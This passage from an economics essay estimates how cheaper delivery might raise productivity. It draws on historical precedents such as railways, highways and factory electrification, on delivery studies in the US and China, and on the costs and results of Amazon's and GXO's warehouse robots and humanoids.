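The road network grew by 4% a year before 1973 and 1% a year afterwards. Productivity growth in an industry with a vehicle share of 5%, when the average was 1.6%, should therefore have slowed by about 2.2 percentage points more than in the average industry. Vehicle-heavy industries did tend to slow more. For the whole economy, the estimate implies that roads added 1.4 points a year to productivity growth before 1973 (22 × 1.6% × 4%) and about 0.4 points afterwards.

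If that is right, the highways did more than the internet. IT's extra contribution after 1995 was 0.73 points a year for nine years, about half as much as the highways' and for half as long. But the estimate looks too high. It implies that making the road network 1% larger raises output 22 times as much as adding 1% more vehicles. It also implies that every extra dollar spent on roads added more than a dollar to GDP every year. The correlation between vehicle use and the slowdown also ranges from −0.24 to −0.43, depending on which unusual industries Fernald leaves out.

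The return was high, Fernald (1999) argues, because the first network linked places that had no fast road between them, while later roads mostly duplicated it. He concludes that a second interstate system would not be as productive as the first. He cannot confirm this from his data, because the network grew so steadily after 1973 that the return on new roads could have been zero or quite high. Extra traffic also began to slow everyone else down after 1973. In *Roads to Prosperity or Bridges to Nowhere?*, Leduc and Wilson (2012) found that later highway spending raised productivity only temporarily.

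Driverless vans would run on the existing road network and add to its traffic. Drones and Pipedream's pipes are closer to a new network, so the highways are a better precedent for them. But a first network is valuable because it reaches places that people could not reach quickly before, and almost every American home is already on a road.

### Mail order and Walmart

Home delivery also became much cheaper in the early 1900s. American farm families once had to collect their mail from town. The Post Office began experimenting with free rural delivery in 1896 and made it permanent in 1902, but it still refused parcels over four pounds, which private express companies carried instead. Parcel post removed that limit in January 1913, and the Post Office carried about 300 million parcels in the first six months. Mail-order houses such as Sears and Montgomery Ward could then reach almost any farm.

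Mail order gave families with one general store nearby more choice and gave the local shopkeeper a rival, as online shopping did later. This gain is hard to measure separately from the effects of cars and better roads, which were spreading at the same time. Sears began opening shops in 1925, once farmers could drive to town. Home delivery can lose business when it gets easier to travel to a shop.

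Walmart cut the cost of supplying its stores by clustering them around its own distribution centres, restocking them with its own trucks, and moving many goods from incoming to outgoing trucks without storing them. In *The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and Economies of Density* (2011), Thomas Holmes inferred the savings from clustering by examining how close together Walmart put its stores, even though neighbouring stores took each other's customers. He found large savings that probably went well beyond the cost of trucking. For example, a store near its distribution centre can restock quickly and hold less stock.

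The McKinsey Global Institute's 2001 study of the productivity boom traced roughly half of the acceleration after 1995 to retailing and wholesaling. It found that Walmart sold 40% more per worker than its rivals in 1987 and 48% more in 1995. Rivals then copied its methods and raised their own productivity by 28% between 1995 and 1999. Walmart had already been ahead for at least eight years, so the largest effect on national productivity came when other firms caught up. If one company automated its deliveries first, the largest effect would probably also come when others copied it. Walmart's methods relied on bar codes and computers, so these gains overlap with the gains from IT.

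### Why factories gained so late from electric motors

Around 1900, roughly two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the drive power in American factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!, takes the 5% figure from a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. The motors' share was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturers' total factor productivity grew by less than 1% a year in the three decades before 1919 and by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

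Part of the delay came from existing factory buildings. Steam-powered factories had several floors built around one large engine so that shafts and belts could reach every machine. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that owners had little reason to scrap a factory of this kind while it was still sound. Many added electric motors that each turned a shaft for a group of machines, which saved some energy but left the layout unchanged.

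The larger gains came when firms built new factories and gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, buildings could be lighter and single-storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer went back and forth. They could also rearrange one department without stopping the others. Much of the saving was therefore in moving goods around the factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) likewise concludes that getting more output from the same workers and capital mattered more than saving energy.

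David and Wright give electricity only part of the credit. Power from utilities became much cheaper after about 1914. Immigration from Europe collapsed during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it, so real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to save labour, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave them the money to build. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries.

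A robot that picks groceries from the shelves of an ordinary supermarket is like an electric motor turning an old factory shaft. The store's wide aisles, displays and car park are there for customers who come in person. A business designed for machines might replace the shop with small depots close to homes. Owners will not abandon sound stores and warehouses just because a better layout exists, so the full gain could take decades even if the robots work well. If the 1920s are a guide, much of it might then arrive within about ten years.

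### What another fall in cost could add

Freight on busy routes is now so cheap that there is little left to save. Vernon estimates that a full truck can carry a pallet 450 miles for about $40. If the pallet holds 1,000 jars of pasta sauce that sell for $4 each, freight costs 4 cents a jar, so even free trucking would lower the price by at most 1%.

Returns diminished even while the railways were still growing. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculated how productive the economy of 1890 would have been with only the lines of earlier years:

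| Network available in 1890 | Productivity loss | Gain from the following decade's lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | |
| Lines of 1850 | 22.3% | 6.7 points |
| Lines of 1860 | 15.6% | 5.7 points |
| Lines of 1870 | 9.9% | 7.3 points |
| Lines of 1880 | 2.6% | 2.6 points |

Builders laid more track in the 1880s than in any earlier decade, and it added the least.

But a cost that is a small share of the price can still have a large effect. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also found that doubling rail rates would have lowered productivity by 8.7%, even though trains would still have cost about an eighteenth as much as wagons. In the late 1950s the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz studied how containers would affect New York's factories. He predicted that clothing, the region's biggest manufacturing industry, would be little affected because it was not "transport-sensitive". He did not foresee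 that factories far away could ship almost anything to American customers. Suppose a foreign factory can make a $20 shirt for $3 less. Its owner will export nothing while shipping, theft and delay cost $3.50, but may take the whole market once they cost $2.50, a saving of only 5% of the shirt's price.

The expensive part of moving goods has also changed. By Vernon's figures, moving a ton one mile costs at least 50 times as much in local delivery as in a full truck. In 1890, it cost about 37 times as much by wagon as by train. Handling remains expensive too. Railways and containers brought their large gains by removing expensive steps like these, and the cost gap that robots might close is now wider than the one that railways closed.

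However, that gap applies to fewer goods. Most of what a farm sold in 1890 began its journey on a wagon. American firms now spend only about 0.8% of GDP on parcels, because shoppers carry most of their purchases home. If robots cut the cost of parcels by 97%, as much as trains undercut wagons, firms would save just under 0.8% of GDP. Shoppers would also save time worth between 0.1% and 1.2% of GDP, depending on how much people value speed.

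A larger total would need the kind of growth that Hornbeck and Rotemberg found around the railways, where the full gain was three times the freight saving. The savings estimated earlier from cheaper parcels and freight come to 2.3% of GDP, and tripling them gives about 7%. IT's extra contribution after 1995 was worth about 5% of GDP, or nearly 7% of output in nonfarm business, which is three-quarters of the economy. The gap between what inputs are worth and what they cost in American manufacturing was about 0.3 in 1997, more than twice the average for 1890, which gives some support for using the multiplier.

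But the railways had this effect because they let farms and factories grow in places that were once too remote. Driverless freight could do something similar for a small manufacturer who now pays $376 to ship one pallet, but a drone that delivers toothpaste from a shop two miles away gives the toothpaste manufacturer no reason to expand its factory or move it.

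## Experiments and natural experiments with faster or cheaper delivery

Railways and highways mainly cut the cost of long journeys, while robots would save most on the last few miles. Over the past two decades delivery has become faster, slower or newly available for particular groups of shoppers, often for reasons that had nothing to do with them. Economists can compare these shoppers with others whose delivery stayed the same. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences:

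effect = change among shoppers whose delivery changed − change among shoppers whose delivery did not

If sales rose by 9% where delivery got faster and by 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. This estimate is reliable only if sales in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Most of the studies also measure sales at a single company, and some of the increase may have come from its competitors.

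### A few days faster

An American clothing retailer that had shipped all its online orders from one distribution centre in the east opened a second in the west. Western customers began receiving their parcels sooner, without any announcement. Fisher, Gallino and Xu (2019) found that online sales in the west rose by 3.8%, according to the American Marketing Association's *Is Faster Delivery Worth It for Your Firm's Bottom Line?* Those customers also bought 1.8% more in the retailer's shops. Each business day saved added about 1.5% to online sales, starting from a delivery time of seven business days.

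Cutting the full seven days would raise online sales by about 10% if every day had the same effect, but the early days probably matter more than the later ones. Columbia Business School's *Delivery Time Battle* describes a study of price quotes and purchases at a laboratory supplier, where the chance of a sale dropped steeply once delivery took more than a week. On average, delivering one day sooner raised demand by 1.98%, as much as a price cut of 3.14%.

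That price equivalent gives a rough value for faster delivery. Dolfen and colleagues estimate that online retail made up 5% of American consumption in 2017, or almost 8% including travel bookings and rides, which need no delivery. If delivery two days sooner were worth 6.3% of the price of the retail goods, the gain would be about 0.3% of consumption (6.3% of 5%). Laboratories are unusual customers, however, since a missing reagent can hold up a whole team. Neither study covers going from next-day to ten-minute delivery, which could replace trips to the shop as well as speed up online orders.

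Retailers can also raise sales just by promising faster delivery. *Sooner or Later?* reports an experiment at Collage.com, a seller of customised photo products, that changed the delivery estimates on the website but not the actual delivery speed. Faster estimates raised sales and profits, but customers returned more products and were less likely to buy again.

### Two days without the best courier

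In June 2017 Alibaba, China's largest online retail platform, removed the courier SF Express from its shipping options for 42 hours. SF Express had the best reputation for delivery in the country. The companies had fallen out over data, and Caixin Global's *Top Courier Spars With Leading Logistics Firm Over Data* (2017) reports that SF Express accused Alibaba's logistics arm, Cainiao, of unreasonable demands for proprietary information. Shoppers had no part in the dispute, so the removal is a good natural experiment.

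Cui, Li and Li's *Value of High-Quality Logistics* tracked 129,448 products and estimated that losing SF Express cut sales by 14.56%. Expensive products lost more, presumably because buyers worried about damage or theft. Bestsellers also lost more than obscure products, and the paper suggests this is because customers could easily find them on other platforms.

A fall of almost 15% in two days looks much larger than the effect in the American study, but the two are hard to compare. Some Alibaba customers probably bought elsewhere and others could wait until SF Express returned, so Chinese households may have bought almost as much as usual that week. The episode is also a warning for the "physical internet", because carriers on an open network would have to share data, which is what these two companies disagreed about.

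### What Amazon saved by moving closer

Amazon grew from five fulfilment centres in the United States in 1999 to 128 in 2018, and the average distance from customers to the nearest centre fell from 308 miles to 67. *Nexus Tax Laws and Economies of Density in E-Commerce* (Houde, Newberry and Seim, 2017) estimates how much this saved, although Amazon does not publish its shipping costs for each centre.

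Houde and colleagues used a quirk of tax law to estimate what shorter deliveries were worth to Amazon. For most of the period, an online retailer had to collect a state's sales tax only if it had a physical presence there. A new warehouse therefore shortened the journey to local customers but made Amazon's goods more expensive for them, by 6.5% on average. The researchers compared the sequence in which Amazon opened its centres with 5,577 alternatives in which a centre swapped places with one that opened later. Assuming Amazon chose the more profitable sequence, they estimated that each 100 miles cut from the journey was worth about 34 cents per order. Sorting its own parcels near the warehouse, instead of paying a carrier to do it, saved another 52 cents.

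| Estimated cost per order | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | $1.99 | $0.29 |
| Warehouse labour | $0.55 | $0.51 |
| Rent and the cost of crowded locations | $0.17 | $0.30 |
| Total (rounded) | $2.71 | $1.11 |

Shipping costs fell by 85%, but total costs fell by only 59%, because labour costs hardly changed and warehouses near cities were more expensive. By 2018 labour was the largest cost, and it is the one warehouse robots would reduce.

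The 29 cents is far below the actual cost of shipping a parcel because the method captures only costs that vary with the warehouse's location. A van driver's walk to the door costs the same wherever the parcel started, so the table leaves out this expensive last step. Amazon's saving therefore came mostly from the middle mile and sorting.

Amazon's growth itself lowered its costs, an effect that Hulten's formula leaves out. Houde and colleagues calculate that it pays to run 30 or more centres instead of 12 above 500 million orders a year, and more than 90 at 3 billion orders. A saving of $1.60 on each of 3 billion orders comes to $4.8 billion, or about 0.02% of American GDP in 2018, so the warehouses greatly reduced Amazon's costs but had little direct effect on the economy.

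Customers' spending at Amazon did not depend on how far they lived from a warehouse. Houde and colleagues think this is because Amazon delivered equally fast everywhere, so their data cannot show what speed is worth. Price mattered, since households that paid no sales tax spent 9.8% more at Amazon than those that paid the average rate. The published version, Houde, Newberry and Seim (2023), adds that taxing all online orders alike would have raised rival retailers' profits, which suggests part of Amazon's extra sales came from those rivals.

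### From the pickup point to the door

Many parcels in China are not delivered to the customer's home. Cainiao runs a network of neighbourhood pickup points called Cainiao Stations. One customer who lived a kilometre from a station complained in a review that the trip was "so annoying". In 2021 Cainiao began adding home delivery, one group of stations at a time.

In *The Value of Last-Mile Delivery in Online Retail*, Lu, Cui and colleagues studied the effect of home delivery on the purchases of about 100,000 customers in 284 cities over two years. Customers who got home delivery placed 1.3 to 1.7 more orders a month on Alibaba's platform, an increase of roughly 11% to 18%, depending on whether they were compared with similar customers in the same city or with others at the same station.

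Stations did not join the programme at random, so the researchers ran several checks. Before getting home delivery, customers had not been increasing their orders any faster than others. The researchers also reran the analysis as if customers who got the service in August had received it in April, and found no effect until August. These checks make a real effect likely, but they cannot rule out that customers who were about to shop more were also the first to take up home delivery, which would make the estimate too high.

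Even so, this is a larger response than the American clothing retailer got from delivering a day or two faster. Customers may care more about being spared the last kilometre than about getting the parcel sooner. Some of the extra orders presumably replaced purchases in local shops, so total consumption must have risen by less.

### Robots on Chinese campuses

Cainiao has also put small driverless vehicles on university campuses, where they carry parcels from the station to students' buildings. *Value of Autonomous Last-mile Delivery* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tracked customers at three universities for three years. Those who adopted robot delivery later placed 21% more orders than similar customers who did not. The effect was smaller when the service carried a fee. Students chose whether to use the robots, so the increase applies to adopters, not the whole campus. If one student in ten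 adopted the service and ordered 21% more, the campus would order about 2% more.

In a larger dataset, robots delivered fewer than 2% of parcels. *Human or Robot?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,453,438 parcels that reached 32 campus stations between January and November 2024. Every station offered delivery by robot or human courier for a fee. Students paid for delivery of only 241,517 parcels, or 3.2%, and customers collected the rest themselves. Robots carried 57% of the delivered parcels.

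Price is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the fees were already tiny. The robot's fee was between 1.5 and 2.8 yuan, or about 20 to 40 US cents, where Li and colleagues report it. That is well under McCurrach's one-dollar target for hyperlogistics, though it covers only the trip from the station to the building.

But the station was also close. If it were 300 metres from a student's room, fetching a parcel would take about seven minutes. For a student who values time at 15 yuan an hour, that is worth 1.8 yuan, about the same as the fee. Anyone who picks up two parcels at once, or passes the station on the way to lunch, loses less and has no reason to pay the fee. By contrast, a two-mile drive to a shop costs an American more than $6 at Dolfen and colleagues' estimate of $3.18 per mile.

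The 3.2% may also be somewhat too low, because delivery may have been unavailable at some stations for part of the year. One part of the analysis has 172 monthly station records, while 32 stations over 11 months would give 352. If delivery ran in only half the months, students would have chosen it for nearly 7% of parcels while it was available, which is still a small share.

Four stations changed their fees during the study:

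| Change in fee | Change in robots' share of delivered parcels |
|---|---|
| Courier: 2 yuan to 1 yuan | −27 points |
| Courier: 1 yuan to free | −20 points |
| Robot: 2.2 yuan to 2.8 yuan | −1 point |
| Robot: 1.5 yuan to 2.5 yuan | −15 points |

Students who had decided on delivery switched readily between robots and couriers to save a yuan (about 14 cents), which suggests that most did not care much who brought the parcel. But the comparison leaves out students who walked to the station, so it cannot show how many of them would choose delivery if it were free.

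Privacy was one reason students preferred robots. They were 11 percentage points more likely to choose a robot for contraceptives, sex toys or lingerie, though the difference fell to 2 points when Li and colleagues compared each student's choices only with their own other choices. Li and colleagues also report that a 1% rise in a parcel's value makes a robot 0.97% more likely, but their coefficient implies a much smaller effect. Doubling the value adds less than one percentage point, so students trusted robots with expensive goods about as much as with cheap ones.

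### Delivery comes to Chinese villages

Distances were much greater in the Chinese countryside, where people made about half their retail purchases outside the village and the round trip to the nearest town took an hour on average. From 2014 to 2018, the Chinese government and a large online retailer connected more than 40,000 villages to online shopping. The retailer built warehouses near county towns and paid the full cost of carrying parcels between the town and the village. It also put a terminal in each village, with a manager who helped people buy and sell.

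For *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce* (2021), Couture, Faber and colleagues persuaded the company to choose at random which villages to connect first. They assigned 60 villages to join and 40 to wait, in eight counties across three provinces, and surveyed households before the launch and a year later. Only 38 of the 60 joined, mostly because people who had applied to manage a terminal turned down the job, and 5 of the 40 joined early. The researchers corrected for this by using the random assignment to predict which villages took part.

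The villages already had internet access, so the experiment isolates the effect of delivery and the terminal. It also tests whether cheap transport lets remote producers grow, as it did along the American railways.

Incomes barely changed. The survey estimate was a fall of 15 yuan per person a month, compared with an average income of about 916 yuan in the villages that waited, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a gain of about a quarter. The company's shipping records are stronger evidence. More than two years after joining, the average village was sending out about ten parcels a month, weighing 30 kilograms in total. Even if the parcels were worth as much per kilogram as China's exports, and all the money stayed in the village, they would have raised local income by at most 0.17%.

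Cheap shipping helps only producers who have something that distant customers want. The main earner was a farmer in 60% of households, and very few people started selling online. Journalists and officials had based their hopes on the successes, known as "Taobao villages", where online selling had taken off. Alibaba's marketplace had given that label to more than 3,000 villages by 2018. Couture and colleagues suggest that business training or loans might help other villages succeed too, but their experiment included neither. The weight of shipments rose by about half between the end of the first year and the end of the second, though from a very low level.

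Shoppers did better. About 14% of households in connected villages used the new service, and users spent about 14% of their retail budget through it. Couture and colleagues estimated the gain in living standards using the Visa study's reasoning that the more spending people move to a new option, the more it must be worth to them. The gain was equivalent to a 5.6% fall in the cost of retail goods for users and a 0.8% fall for the average household. Retail makes up 55% of household spending, so the average gain was about 0.45% of total household spending. That is near the bottom of the range for online shopping in the United States and Japan.

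| Group | Effective fall in the cost of retail goods |
|---|---|
| All households | 0.8% |
| Households that used the service | 5.6% |
| Users, for durable goods such as appliances | 19.9% |
| Users, for other goods | 3.8% |

Nearly all the benefit came from delivery. In the about 15% of villages where commercial couriers already operated, adding a terminal had no measurable effect. In the others, about 11% more households began to use the service. Users tended to be younger, richer and further from town. Households whose main earner was 25 gained about 1.5%, while those whose main earner was over 60 gained almost nothing. Prices in village shops did not fall, although shops seem to have stocked a few more new products.

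The company had picked all 100 villages as promising places to expand, so an ordinary village would probably gain less. Couture and colleagues also lacked the figures to subtract the transport subsidy, so the gain for shoppers does not measure the net gain for society.

### Blood and vaccines by drone

Some goods are worth far more if they arrive within the hour. Since 2016 the American company Zipline has flown blood to Rwandan hospitals in small drones that drop their packages by parachute. Nisingizwe and colleagues (*The Lancet Global Health*, 2022) analysed 12,733 blood orders for 20 health facilities between 2017 and 2019. The average drone delivery took about 50 minutes, 79 minutes less than the estimated time by road. The saving ranged from 3 minutes to 3.5 hours, depending on distance and road conditions.

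Faster delivery also reduced waste. Blood expires, and a hospital that is hours from the blood bank has to keep units of every type for emergencies. If 20 hospitals each keep three units of a rare type, they hold 60 in total, and many will expire before a patient needs them. A central store within an hour of all 20 could supply them with far fewer. Nisingizwe and colleagues found that a year after the drones arrived, 67% fewer units were expiring. Pipedream's plan for a shared pool of screwdrivers relies on the same principle.

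Zipline began flying vaccines and medicines in Ghana in 2019. The company reports that in an evaluation by the research organisation IDinsight, vaccine shortages at clinics were 60% shorter and days without critical supplies fell by 21%.

The Rwandan study estimated road times rather than recording them, and it compared waste before and after the drones arrived without a control group of hospitals that had no drones, so other improvements in the blood service could explain part of the drop. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, because a drone reaches a remote hospital sooner than a car on a bad road. The result is harder to apply to ordinary goods. The 12,733 orders average about 12 a day for all 20 facilities combined, and few groceries are as valuable for their weight as a unit of blood, which weighs about a pound and can save a life.

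### Where couriers are already cheap

Customers care more about a delivery's price and speed than about who carries it, so countries with cheap couriers offer a partial preview of cheap robot delivery. China is the largest example. Cheap same-day or next-day delivery has become normal there, according to Swissnex's *Beyond Speed*. China's State Post Bureau counted about 175 billion express parcels in 2024, which earned couriers about 1.4 trillion yuan. That is about 8 yuan ($1.10) per parcel and 124 parcels per person.

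The shipping company Pitney Bowes counted about 22 billion parcels in the US that year, or 66 per person. Carriers earned around $9 per parcel. So delivery in China costs about an eighth as much, and people there receive a little less than twice as many parcels. If price were the only difference between the two countries, this would mean that demand for parcels responds only weakly to price.

GDP per person is also about six times higher in the United States than in China, and richer people buy more things. At American incomes, Chinese consumers would presumably order many more parcels, so the comparison understates the effect of a low price. Low wages are much of the reason Chinese couriers are cheap, but they also make the time saved by avoiding a trip to the store worth less to a Chinese shopper than to an American. Robots could lower the price of delivery while wages stay high, a combination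 that no country with cheap couriers has.

Density pushes in the other direction, because a courier in a Chinese city can leave hundreds of parcels at one station or apartment block, while an American driver stops at one house after another. Many of the cheap parcels therefore go only as far as a pickup point, where the customer collects them. Delivery to an American door at a price of $1 would require a much better machine. Density can also reduce demand for delivery, because crowded cities have more shops. A study of Chinese cities that Couture and colleagues cite found that the online share of shopping was higher in smaller cities, by 1.2 percentage points for every 10% difference in population.

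China's parcel volume also grew more than fivefold between 2016 and 2024, while economic growth slowed from nearly 7% a year to about 5%. The slowdown had many other causes, including a slump in property, so it doesn't show that parcels had no effect. But if cheap delivery speeds up a whole economy, the lack of any acceleration in China needs an explanation.

India comes closer to delivery within minutes. Companies such as Blinkit and Zepto keep groceries in small neighbourhood warehouses that are closed to the public, and riders on scooters aim to reach customers in around ten minutes. The consultancy Bain estimated the sector's 2024 sales at $6 billion to $7 billion, about a tenth of online retail in India and under 1% of all retail. Sales were growing very fast, which suggests that many people value speed when it is cheap.

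However, most customers live in the better-off districts of large cities, and the service is cheap partly because they earn far more than the riders. Those cities have small shops on almost every street, and many already deliver, so the new services replace errands that were already short. Errands are longer in an American suburb, which makes each delivery more valuable, but also more expensive because fewer homes are within a few minutes of any warehouse.

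## Robots working in warehouses, including humanoids

Someone has to find and pack goods before a scooter rider or drone can deliver them. Houde and colleagues found that this labour hardly got cheaper at Amazon between 2000 and 2018, but robots are now taking over some of the work. According to *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026), Amazon has "well over a million, maybe even 1.5 million" robots, about as many as its operations employees worldwide. Most of these robots only carry shelves, so their number is a poor guide to how much labour they save.

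### Which machine does which job

| Machine | Work it takes over | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf-carrying robots | Walking to the shelves | Put items in and take them out |
| Cart movers, such as Amazon's Proteus | Pushing loaded carts across the dock | Load awkward items |
| Sorting arms, such as Robin and Cardinal | Lifting parcels and sorting them by destination | Clear jams and handle odd shapes |
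| Touch-sensing arms, such as Vulcan | Storing and picking single items | Check items and feed the machine |
| Truck unloaders, such as Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Lifting boxes out of trailers | Deal with loose or damaged freight |
| Humanoids, such as Agility Robotics' Digit | Carrying totes between other machines | Most other tasks |

In a traditional warehouse, a picker walks from shelf to shelf with a list of orders. In 2012, Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, whose robots bring the shelves to the picker. The robots follow a grid of markers on the floor and carry fabric shelving units to work stations around the edge of the storage area. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (Keith and La, 2024) also describes a less disruptive change, in which the picker stays among the shelves and a robot drives up to collect each item. These robots find their way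 with cameras and lidar, so the warehouse needs no floor markers.

Suppose a warehouse worker picks 60 items an hour, spending 36 seconds walking and 24 seconds handling for each one. If robots removed all the walking, the worker could pick at most 150 items an hour.

Handling items is much harder to automate. In a 2015 Amazon contest, robots took mixed items from shelves. The best one picked about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person can pick about 400 an hour with few mistakes, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016). Ten years later, Amazon published results for a robot that put items onto shelves at nearly a worker's pace.

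### The stowing robot

Amazon's workers stow newly arrived items more than 14 billion times a year. The items go into fabric bookcases, whose bins have elastic bands across the front to stop things falling out. A worker usually moves the band and the bin's contents with one hand and pushes the new item in with the other.

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon's engineers split this job among several devices. A person checks each item and puts it on a conveyor, which fills a wall of 32 slots. Cameras scan each arriving bookcase, and software estimates how much room the robot could make in every bin. The software chooses the item, bin and movement that should maximize the hourly rate. One machine hooks the bands open. A robot arm slides a thin aluminium plank into the bin, pushes the contents aside and measures the force to work out how much room it has made. Small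 conveyor belts inside its gripper then feed the item into the gap.

The robot completed more than 500,000 stows in one fulfilment centre, about as many as Amazon's workers do in 20 minutes. Observers checked 100,000 recent attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% |
| Robot kept the item for another try | 9.3% |
| An item fell on the floor | 3.8% |
| An item was damaged | 0.2% |
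| Other fault, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour and people on the same floor stowed 243. Failed attempts slowed the robots considerably. When a bin had free space, 91% of attempts succeeded, and each stowed item took about 12 seconds, including time spent on failed attempts. When the robot had to push things aside, 67% succeeded, and each stowed item took about 23 seconds on the same basis. In a separate test at one station, software that had learned from earlier attempts raised the rate from 308 items an hour to 326.

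The labour saving depends less on the robot's speed than on how many robots one person can feed, which is three. Hudson and colleagues designed the system to stow 80% of the items in a warehouse. For 1,000 items, the work would divide like this:

| | Hours of labour |
|---|---|
| People stow everything (1,000 ÷ 243) | 4.1 |
| Person feeds robots with 800 items (800 ÷ 672) | 1.2 |
| People stow the other 200 (200 ÷ 243) | 0.8 |
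| Total with robots | 2.0 |

The robots would therefore halve the labour. But they would also cause about 45 faults, and if a person took one minute to fix each, total labour would rise to 2.8 hours and the saving would drop to a third. Maintenance would reduce the saving further.

Stowing 14 billion items a year at 243 an hour takes about 58 million hours. If labor costs $30 an hour, halving that time would save about $0.9 billion a year, or about 0.003% of American GDP, though stowing is only one of many warehouse tasks. Hudson and colleagues also suggest a more modest use, with robots filling only the top rows. They estimate that people would then stow 4.5% faster and no longer need step ladders.

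### Savings and setbacks at Amazon

Amazon says that DeepFleet, an AI model that plans routes for its mobile robots, cuts their travel time by 10%. If a robot spends half its time travelling, it could make about 5% more trips, which is like adding 50,000 robots to a fleet of a million. This saves Amazon money on robots, but it saves labour only where workers were waiting for shelves to arrive.

Amazon's fulfilment centre in Shreveport, Louisiana, which opened in 2024, combines many of its newer machines. Amazon put the saving there at about 25% of the cost of handling an order in busy periods. In the earlier example of an $8 delivery, picking cost $2, so cutting that by a quarter would reduce the total by about 6%. Warehouse workers' pay and benefits come to roughly 0.36% of American GDP, so saving a quarter of that in all American warehouses would be worth about 0.09% of GDP.

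Morgan Stanley expects Amazon's warehouse robots to save $10 billion a year by 2030. *Beyond the humanoid hype* (Moulin, 2025) uses this estimate to argue for specialised machines. The savings would be large for one company, but only about 0.03% of GDP.

Amazon is still adding warehouse robots. By June 2026, its Proteus robot was moving carts of up to nearly 400 kilograms at 25 American sites, but only in dock areas, according to Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). A version that can cross the whole warehouse floor is due in Europe in the first half of 2027. Amazon also plans to bring STARK, a tote-handling system it first tried in Barcelona, to 15 European sites by 2027.

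Amazon presented Blue Jay in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, though it said it would use the underlying technology in other projects. Blue Jay was a group of robotic arms that picked, stowed and consolidated items in one place instead of three. Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, reported that Amazon had developed it in just over a year, compared with three or more for earlier systems, and that it could handle about 75% of the types of items Amazon stores. Amazon gave no figure for speed or cost per item. At the time, it was testing Blue Jay at a site in South Carolina and expected it to become a core technology for same-day delivery.

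In August 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon plans a 2028 pilot of fully automated delivery stations, the depots where workers sort parcels for the vans. Amazon objected to the figures in the story. If the plan works, it would automate one of the steps closest to the customer, but there will be no operating results before the pilot.

### Humanoids in paid service and on trial

Far fewer humanoids are at work. About 20,000 were installed worldwide in 2025, but only a few thousand were doing useful jobs, according to an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Most of the others were bought for entertainment.

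The longest-running paid deployment of humanoid robots in a warehouse is in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where the contract logistics company GXO handles goods for the clothing brand Spanx. After a pilot in late 2023, GXO signed a multi-year agreement to rent Digit robots (Agility Robotics, 2024). GXO says Digit takes totes from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors.

| Robot and customer | Status | Published results |
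|---|---|---|
| Digit, GXO in Georgia | Paid service since 2024 | Three robots, more than 100,000 totes, about 98% accuracy "while on-task" |
| Digit, Schaeffler's American factories | In use | Three robots according to Schaeffler, eight according to Agility |
| Digit, Toyota in Canada | Paid agreement after a pilot | Seven robots contracted, three being installed in April 2026 |
| Apollo, GXO | Tests | 96% of a person's productivity in tasks such as kitting |
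| G2, a Chinese factory robot | Eight-hour trial | 2,283 tasks without an error |

The figure for Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, comes from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). Kitting means gathering the items that belong in one set. A score close to a person's is encouraging, but a test can leave out the hours when a robot is charging, broken or waiting for help.

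The Georgia total of 100,000 totes from June 2024 to October 2026 averages about 120 a day, or 40 for each of three robots. A person who took 20 seconds per tote could move 100,000 in about 14 weeks of full-time work. The true total may be well above 100,000, and GXO may not have had three robots throughout, so these figures don't measure Digit's speed. But at that pace, one person could move even three times as many totes in less than a year.

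Agility also reports more than 65,000 operating hours for Digit. The Robot Report gives this as the total across nine customer sites, but 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026), a Chinese account of Agility's filing with American regulators, describes the nine as sites where Digit is working or soon will be. Dividing the totes by the hours would not give a valid rate, because the totes come from only one site. Nexithon Technologies found that no company publishes totes per robot per hour, uptime or how often a person has to step in. A customer would need all three to know whether a robot pays for itself.

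GXO is ordering more humanoids all the same. It will put Digit into warehouses in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee, from early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). It has signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollos over four years. The robots must first meet agreed targets for productivity and safety in trials that begin in 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). A thousand robots would be few compared with GXO's 150,000 employees. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that its humanoids have not yet earned a return and that he expects one in a couple of years.

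### What a humanoid costs per hour

In Agility's accounts, the venture capital firm Dynamo found that an investor bought five Digit robots in a deal worth $1.05 million, or $210,000 each. Agility's 2025 revenue was $1.78 million, and the cost of those sales was $4.47 million. Nearly two-thirds of that revenue came from related parties, such as its own investors, so the $210,000 price may differ from what an ordinary customer would pay. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $174,362 and Agility sold no robots.

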